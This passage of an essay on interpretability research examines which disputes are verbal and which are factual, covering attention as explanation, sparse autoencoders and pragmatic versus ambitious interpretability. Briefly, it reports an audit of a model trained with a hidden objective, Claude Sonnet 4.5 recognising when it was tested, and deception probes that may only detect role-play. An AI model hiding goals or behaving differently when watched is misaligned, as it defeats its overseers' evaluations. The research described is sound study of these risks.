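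This shows that a familiar word can have an unfamiliar effect on a model, which is a good reason to be careful with labels that models write. But the effect isn't evidence that the model has an unfamiliar concept, since brevity is an ordinary human one. A person who heard the odd request for "a lack answer" might also guess that something should be missing from it. Another of their new words came closer to a machine concept. It was used to request answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability, a standard that comes from a machine and has no everyday name.

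In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) consider a stronger possibility, that a model might use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call these xeno-representations. The mathematical part of their argument is that an idealized network's internal states have more possible properties than there are finite descriptions, so some properties must have no finite description.

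The argument is valid, but it establishes little about real networks. It assumes an idealized network with infinitely many possible states, whereas a real one stores its numbers with limited precision and so has finitely many. In principle, a very long list could describe any property of those states. The same reasoning would apply to an idealized weather system, which nobody thinks has concepts. Pierucci and colleagues accept that whether trained models use any indescribable properties is an empirical question.

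Arguments about theory-laden terms are more persuasive when they separate designation from interpretation. Researchers can name a state, find it again, intervene on it and measure the effects before anyone knows what it represents. The label G0034 is a designation of this kind. Lacking a word for something also doesn't necessarily mean lacking the concept. Russian has separate basic words for light blue and dark blue, and English speakers can see the difference even though English uses one basic word for both.

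It is harder to show that no human concept fits a state. A latent that people can't interpret may represent something humans have no concept for, but it may also be an accident of one training run or a mixture of several ordinary concepts. Finding it in other runs and showing that it affects the model's behavior would help rule out an accident, but neither test would rule out a mixture that nobody has separated.

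## Which disputes were about words and which were about networks

Loose words can help a young science, as they helped Dufay, but they also let people argue when they agree about every fact. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers retells William James's story of people arguing about whether a man goes round a squirrel. The man walks quickly around a tree while the squirrel, clinging to the trunk, keeps the trunk between them. He passes north, east, south and west of the squirrel but never gets behind it, because it keeps turning to face him. The people arguing agree about where the man and the squirrel were at every moment and disagree only about how to use "go round".

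### Two tests

Chalmers tests for such disputes by banning the contested word and checking whether the parties can still state something they disagree about. Two people who disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer can drop the word and still disagree about whether the defendant stabbed anyone. Two people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet will struggle to find a disagreement about Pluto itself once they drop "planet". If nothing remains, the dispute was verbal. (Chalmers allows an exception for words so basic that nobody could state the issue without them, and thinks there are few of these.)

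Many disputes are partly verbal. When people argue about what something is, Chalmers suggests replacing the word with numbered versions. One philosopher might say that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another that it is the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices. If they call these freedom₁ and freedom₂, they may find that they still disagree about which one moral responsibility requires, or that they don't disagree at all. Agreement can also be verbal, when people accept the same sentence but mean different things by it.

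Joshi and colleagues make a corresponding proposal for measurement. They want anyone who makes a claim about a network's internals to state the quantity the claim is about, the intervention that would measure it, and the rival hypotheses that the available evidence can't distinguish.

Chalmers's test helps people find out whether they disagree about anything besides a word, and the second test helps them find out whether their evidence could settle the disagreement. The second test mostly removes the apparent conflict over whether Othello-GPT represents its board linearly, because one team had measured whether pieces were black or white and the other had measured whether they were "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was.

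### "This is the sentiment feature"

Joshi and colleagues sort evidence using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one.

| Rung | Possible evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | A probe on layer 12 tells positive texts from negative ones with 92% accuracy | Someone can decode sentiment from layer 12 |
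| Intervention | Adding a vector along the direction makes the model's text more positive | The vector changes sentiment on prompts like the ones tested |
| Counterfactual | For one review the model called negative, a different activation would have led it to answer "positive" | The activation made the difference on that review |

The probe result is an invented example in the paper. Neither that result nor the steering result shows that the model uses this direction in normal operation, and the added vector may carry several concepts.

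A counterfactual claim is about a single past case. To evaluate one, a researcher has to work out what produced the original answer, change one thing, and recalculate with everything else held fixed. Joshi and colleagues say that ordinary patching does only the second step, and that most counterfactual claims in interpretability are really claims about interventions.

This seems too pessimistic about activations. A researcher has all of a network's weights and can rerun the same review with one activation changed and any random choices repeated, and so can calculate what the network would have answered. Doctors can't do this with a patient. The difficulty returns when the change concerns a concept. To ask what the model would have said if the review had been positive, a researcher has to decide what else stays the same. A positive version of "the soup was cold" might be "the soup was hot"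 or "the service was quick", and the two could produce quite different activations.

Even a good answer to the counterfactual question wouldn't justify the word "the", because a second direction might make the same difference. It wouldn't fully justify "sentiment" either. If the positive texts were mostly about films and the negative ones mostly about restaurants, the evidence would fit a topic feature equally well. To rule out topic, the researcher also needs negative texts about films and positive texts about restaurants. Joshi and colleagues say that a label belongs to a direction together with the set of contrasting examples used to test it.

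Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of how often researchers' wording goes beyond their evidence. They used a language model to classify 186 claims from 50 papers, comparing the rung that each claim's wording suggested with the rung that its method could support. The wording was higher in 53.5% of cases. It was two rungs higher in 12.4%, typically because researchers had used a probe and written "encodes". The overall rate was about 53% both in abstracts and elsewhere, so the limited space in abstracts doesn't explain it.

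These figures are based on how a reader could interpret each sentence, which may be stronger than what its author meant. The scheme ignored hedges such as "may encode", and it treated "the circuit" as a claim of uniqueness even when the phrase might only have been a convenient name. Excluding the cases that depended only on such conventions lowered the rate to 47%. Seven language models that repeated the classification agreed only moderately, scoring 0.56 for the gaps on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The scheme also puts "the circuit" on the counterfactual rung, although the paper says elsewhere that uniqueness is a requirement separate from any rung.

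### Is attention explanation?

The best-documented dispute of this kind began with two papers from 2019, before most current interpretability research. Both studied recurrent networks, which read a text in order and produce a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each word. An attention layer gives each hidden state a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and the network classifies the text from the weighted average. Researchers often colored the words by weight and presented the picture as showing the reason for the classification.

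In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights are faithful, meaning that they show why the network gave its answer. If they are, the weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and different weights should lead to different answers. Jain and Wallace found that neither held consistently.

"Attention is not Explanation" ranked the words in each text by attention and by how much a small change to each word would change the output, then compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. On a large set of film reviews, the average correlation was 0.37. The paper also looked for very different attention weights that would leave the output almost unchanged, and often found them. In one negative review, most of the attention was on "waste". Moving it to "was" gave the same score, 0.01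 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

For example, suppose a network scores the phrase "what a waste" and a negative total means a negative review. If each hidden state depends only on its own word, the three states might contribute 0, 0 and −4. Attention weights of (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) then give −3.2, and moving the large weight to "what" gives −0.4. But in a recurrent network, each hidden state can carry information about the whole phrase. If the three states contribute −4, −4 and −4, every set of attention weights gives −4. The weights show which hidden states the network averaged, but not which words those states got their information from.

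Jain and Wallace suspected something like this. When they used a simpler network whose hidden states didn't mix words, the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65. There were exceptions among the recurrent networks too. Changing the weights usually did change the answer for hospital notes that indicated diabetes, which a few words are enough to identify.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlations but not the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text and inserted them by hand, whereas a real network computes its weights with parameters trained together with the rest of the network. Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought that researchers offer attention as *an* explanation, not the only one, so finding another doesn't refute it.

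They first checked whether the networks needed attention. On one set of news articles, a network with learned attention had an F1 score (a combination of two kinds of accuracy, with a maximum of 1) of 0.964, and one forced to weight every word equally had 0.960, so they dropped that dataset. They also retrained the same network from different random starting points, because an artificial change in attention is less impressive if attention varies a lot between ordinary training runs. On the diabetes data, attention varied a lot between these runs for patients without the diagnosis.

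Next they trained an adversary, a complete network, to match the original's answers while using different attention. This partly worked. On film reviews, one such network scored 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. Its attention differed from the original's by 0.41 on average, out of a maximum of about 0.69, which was less than the hand-inserted weights had differed.

Finally, they gave various sets of attention weights to a simple model that processes each word separately, to see which weights improved its performance.

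| Weights given to the simple model | Film reviews | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.888 | 0.699 |
| Taken from the original network | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| Taken from an adversary | 0.700 | 0.503 |

The original network's weights helped most, so they contain information about which words matter. An adversary's weights were much worse on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, about types of anemia, they were just as good, perhaps because the adversary's attention stayed closer to the original's there.

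Much of the conflict disappears if we stop using the word "explanation". Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a reader, or a faithful one. They think the 2019 results don't count against plausible explanations, but should worry anyone who wants one true account of how a network connects its input to its answer. Jain and Wallace had said they were testing faithfulness, and had allowed that a network might have several good explanations.

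The second test separates the papers further, because they measured different things. Jain and Wallace measured how much a given network's answer depends on its attention weights when its hidden states stay fixed. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether another trained network could give the same answers with different attention. Finding such a network doesn't show that the first one ignores its own attention, since two networks can reach the same answers in different ways. Editing the attention weights directly is the better experiment for finding out what one particular network depends on, even though it puts the network in an unnatural state. Training an adversarial network gives better evidence about whether a network's answers determine its attention, and it showed that they often don't.

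Some real disagreement remained about how easily attention can change. Measurement mostly settled it by showing that attention could be changed, but less easily than the first paper had suggested. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) raises a practical question, which is why anyone should prefer attention for finding the input words most responsible for an answer when other methods already exist for exactly that purpose. The methods can be compared without defining "explanation".

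*Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) uses "explanation" in a third sense, so the agreement with Jain and Wallace that its title suggests is partly verbal. Akula and Zhu deliberately considered only tasks where attention agrees well with measures of importance. They tested whether attention helped people trust and rely on the model more appropriately, and concluded that it wasn't suitable. Even perfectly faithful weights could fail as an explanation in this sense. A 2023 survey, *Explainability for Large Language Models*, still described the debate as unlikely to end soon, which is easier to understand if people were using "explanation" in at least three senses.

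### Did sparse autoencoders fail?

In March 2025, Lewis Smith's team at DeepMind published negative results for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and said it would give fundamental research on them a lower priority. The team had tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request missing from the training data. Probes on SAE latents did worse than ordinary linear probes on the activations. Training the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap.

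Other researchers found similar results in the same period. Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with standard methods on 113 datasets, including cases with little data, wrong labels or a change in the type of input, and found no consistent advantage for SAE probes. Wu and colleagues tested ways of steering models towards chosen concepts and found that asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than using SAEs.

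Many people took this to mean that sparse autoencoders had failed, while others continued to publish successes with them. "Failed" is the word to ban here. Without it, at least three separate claims are left:

| Claim about SAE latents | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| They are the variables the network computes with | Doubtful, at least outside a common core |
| They detect or control known concepts better than simpler methods | Mostly negative |
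| They help people notice things they hadn't thought to look for | Some support |

The experiments on harmful intent were about the second claim, but they have some bearing on the first, because a probe built on the network's own variable for harmful intent ought to work on new kinds of request. The probes may have worked poorly, though, because the network has no single variable for harmful intent, or because the SAE missed that variable while finding many others. Dictionaries that change from one training run to the next are more direct evidence against the first claim, and that evidence would be just as strong if the probes had worked well.

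The second claim also doesn't follow from the first. Someone with labeled examples of harmful requests can train a probe directly on them, and the probe can use anything in the activations. An SAE is trained without those labels and loses some information in its reconstruction, so it is at a disadvantage even if most of its latents are real.

Joshi and colleagues attribute the SAEs' poor performance on new kinds of data to a lack of identifiability. They argue that the training data hadn't narrowed down the possible dictionaries enough to determine which latents should generalize, and that this is a reason to improve SAEs rather than discard them. This can't fully explain DeepMind's result, because the ordinary probes had no guarantee of identifiability either and still did better on the same unfamiliar requests.

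The third claim is about cases where nobody has labels yet. DeepMind's team reported that SAEs had helped it find faults in its datasets, such as accidental patterns that gave away the answer. Rajiv Movva and colleagues used SAEs to propose properties of headlines that might explain why readers click on them, then tested the proposals on separate data. A latent that suggests a good hypothesis is useful even if no language model depends on it. Some of the same researchers later argued that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to working with known ones.

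In a more demanding exercise in 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and some of their members used SAEs. But these teams could also search the training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model, so the exercise doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed.

The statement "sparse autoencoders failed" is fair about the hope of finding a network's true variables with the present method, and about several practical tasks where simpler tools won, but it is premature about the use of SAEs for exploration. A factual disagreement remains about how often an SAE reveals something that a person with simpler tools, such as clustering texts or asking a language model to summarize them, would have missed. A fair test would give the two kinds of tool to different teams with the same data and time. Researchers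 also disagree about how much effort the field should spend on SAEs. DeepMind's team said that the field had probably overinvested but that SAEs weren't useless, which was more moderate than the reaction to its results.

### Is the whole approach too reductionist?

Two months later, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott called mechanistic interpretability a misguided quest. They argued that neural networks, like the weather or the brain, are complex systems whose behavior people can't in practice work out from the smallest parts. A large model's weights can take up a terabyte, and there may be no accurate account of them short enough for a person to follow. They recommended working from the top down, starting with patterns of activity that stand for concepts such as honesty. Hendrycks had helped develop one such method, representation engineering.

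Their evidence was about a decade of disappointing results, including those on sparse autoencoders. One of the most telling cases concerns Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. In 2023, DeepMind researchers studied how it answers multiple-choice questions. They found attention heads that pick out the letter of the right answer, apparently by tracking whether an option is first, second, third or fourth. But when the researchers replaced the letters A to D with random ones, this explained only part of what the heads did.

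One reply is that no single level is the mechanistic one in the philosophers' account of mechanisms, so an explanation in terms of directions or groups of heads is just as mechanistic as one in terms of single weights. The study that divided about 130 attention heads into writers, readers and brakes, for example, didn't try to explain each weight. Representation engineering, which Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, reads and changes activations, so it is mechanistic in the broad technical sense, and many people would call it mechanistic interpretability.

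That part of the dispute disappears if both sides drop "mechanistic" and "reductionist" and say whether they mean the study of single neurons and weights or the search for parts and their organization at any level. The critics object mainly to the first project, and the reply mainly defends the second. But the critics can still object to the second, because it assumes that at some level a network has parts with stable roles and that a person could understand the resulting account. The fact that mechanisms have levels doesn't show that a given network has a useful level.

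The comparison with the weather is helpful but doesn't clearly favor either side. Forecasters can ignore individual molecules because physicists know why averages such as pressure and temperature are enough. Nobody has a comparable theory of which details can be ignored in a language model.

Researchers could test the remaining disagreement by fixing the length of an explanation and measuring how much of a network's behavior it accounts for, including on inputs unlike those used to find it. They would replace everything the explanation leaves out and see how well the network still performs. Results so far are mixed. Researchers rebuilt a curve detector from a short description, but the explanation for Chinchilla held only partly, and the largest replacement model built at Anthropic predicted the same next word as the original on about half of prompts.

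These results are consistent with two competing hypotheses. Large networks may have no short and accurate description, as Hendrycks and Hiscott think likely, or researchers may have been describing them in the wrong terms. A decade of failures should make the first more believable, but each failure involved a particular method, and a better one may exist. A success would be more informative, because even one short explanation of an important behavior in a large model would refute the strongest version of the criticism if it held up on new inputs.

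Working from the top down doesn't avoid the problem either. Researchers who find a direction for honesty still need evidence that it tracks honesty and not, say, formality. Steering vectors also work much more reliably for some behaviors than for others. In practice, the two sides disagree about where to start, and both could be right about different tasks.

### Pragmatic or ambitious

By the end of 2025, people who all called their work mechanistic interpretability were having a similar argument. Neel Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind set out what they called a pragmatic vision, in which researchers should choose a goal that matters for safety, find a proxy task on which progress would be evidence of progress towards that goal, and judge their methods by the results. They also recommended trying simple methods first.

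One of their examples came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized when it was being tested, which made its good behavior in tests less reassuring. Before releasing the model, researchers used steering vectors to suppress this recognition and checked whether the model then behaved worse. They could do this without a full account of how the model detects tests.

Leo Gao of OpenAI replied by defending ambitious interpretability, which aims to understand a network's computation as completely as possible. Gao wants circuits that are sufficient for a behavior, so the model can still do it with everything else ablated, and necessary, so the behavior fails without them. Gao expects this deeper understanding to carry over better when models change.

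Gao and colleagues made some progress by training small transformers in which nearly all the weights were zero. The circuits these models used for simple tasks were about a sixteenth of the size of those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. In one task, the model had to close a string in a program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers could follow the circuit step by step as it detected a quotation mark, determined whether it was single or double, and copied the answer to the end of the string. But such models need far more computing power than ordinary ones to reach the same ability, and the results don't show that large ordinary models have circuits as tidy as these.

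The dispute between advocates of pragmatic and ambitious interpretability was never mainly verbal. If we banned the words "understanding" and "interpretability", the two sides would still make different forecasts about which work will be useful on later models, and they would still spend the same money and assign the same people differently. They differ less on methods than the labels suggest, because both use interventions and want measurable feedback. Barez and colleagues list the two approaches among six research orientations, with different goals and trade-offs, and a person could pursue both.

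The two sides also measure different things. The pragmatic side measures success on a proxy task, while the ambitious side measures how well a circuit reproduces a behavior and how much the behavior degrades without that circuit. A method could score well on one measure and poorly on the other. The steering vector for test recognition isn't a circuit, and the quotation-mark circuit has no direct use in safety.

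Joshi and colleagues object that the pragmatic approach still requires the kind of knowledge it was supposed to make optional. Success on a proxy is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out explanations under which the method would pass on the proxy and fail when it matters. For example, a probe for deception might do well on every available test because it detects role-play. To exclude that possibility, a researcher has to learn something about what the probe responds to.

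The objection is strong where nobody can test the real goal directly. For example, no one has a set of confirmed cases in which a very capable model deceived its developers over several months. The objection is weaker where researchers can keep testing on new and varied cases, as DeepMind did with harmful requests. Those tests gave some reason to trust the linear probes, although nobody proved that the probes had found a unique variable. Joshi and colleagues accept that extensive testing partly answers the worry about reliability. They also say that their own approach has not yet been shown to predict failures in advance, so neither side yet has the evidence to settle the dispute.

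Researchers could test the forecasts fairly directly by developing two detectors on the same model, one tuned on proxy tasks and one built from a detailed account of a circuit, and then applying both to the model's successor without changing either approach. If the circuit-based detector kept working more often, that would support Gao's forecast. If both broke and the tuned one was quicker to rebuild, the pragmatic side would have the better argument, at least while new models arrive as quickly as they do now.

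### Does settling words first slow research down?

Researchers might reasonably object to having to define "feature" before running a promising experiment, because definitions take time and can rule out discoveries. The attention dispute seems to support this objection. Two papers with contradictory titles led to better controls and a much clearer picture of what attention weights measure, even though neither paper had settled what "explanation" means.

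Neither test requires a definition in advance. Chalmers thinks arguments over "What is X?" usually aren't worth winning, because several things close to the word's usual meaning may each be useful. Someone who bans the word "explanation" can directly ask whether the weights affect the answer. In 2019 this would have avoided argument without ruling out any experiments, since all of them were already about weights, words and answers.

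The measurement test takes more work. Stating the quantity may take a sentence, but ruling out the rival hypotheses can take months, and proofs of identifiability need assumptions that may not hold for language models. Exploratory work often can't meet that standard, and demanding it would stop some of the research that finds phenomena to describe precisely. It seems reasonable to ask researchers doing exploratory work only to name the rival hypotheses they know of, and to ask for more when somebody plans to rely on the result.

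Sometimes the word itself matters. Chalmers's examples include "torture", where a decision about usage affects how people treat an act, and the terms of a contract. If a regulation required developers to provide an "explanation" of a model's decisions, a plausible explanation and a faithful one would cost very different amounts to produce. The verbal question of which one the regulation meant would have to be settled before anyone could comply.

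Most papers would only need to change a verb, for example by replacing "layer 12 encodes sentiment" with "sentiment is decodable from layer 12", which is about as short. Joshi and colleagues single out a 2026 study of probes that monitor Google's Gemini models, which reports that some probes "fail to generalise" and doesn't say what the model encodes. In their pilot study, papers on applications like this one overstated their evidence at an average rate of 35%, compared with 64% for papers that searched for circuits.
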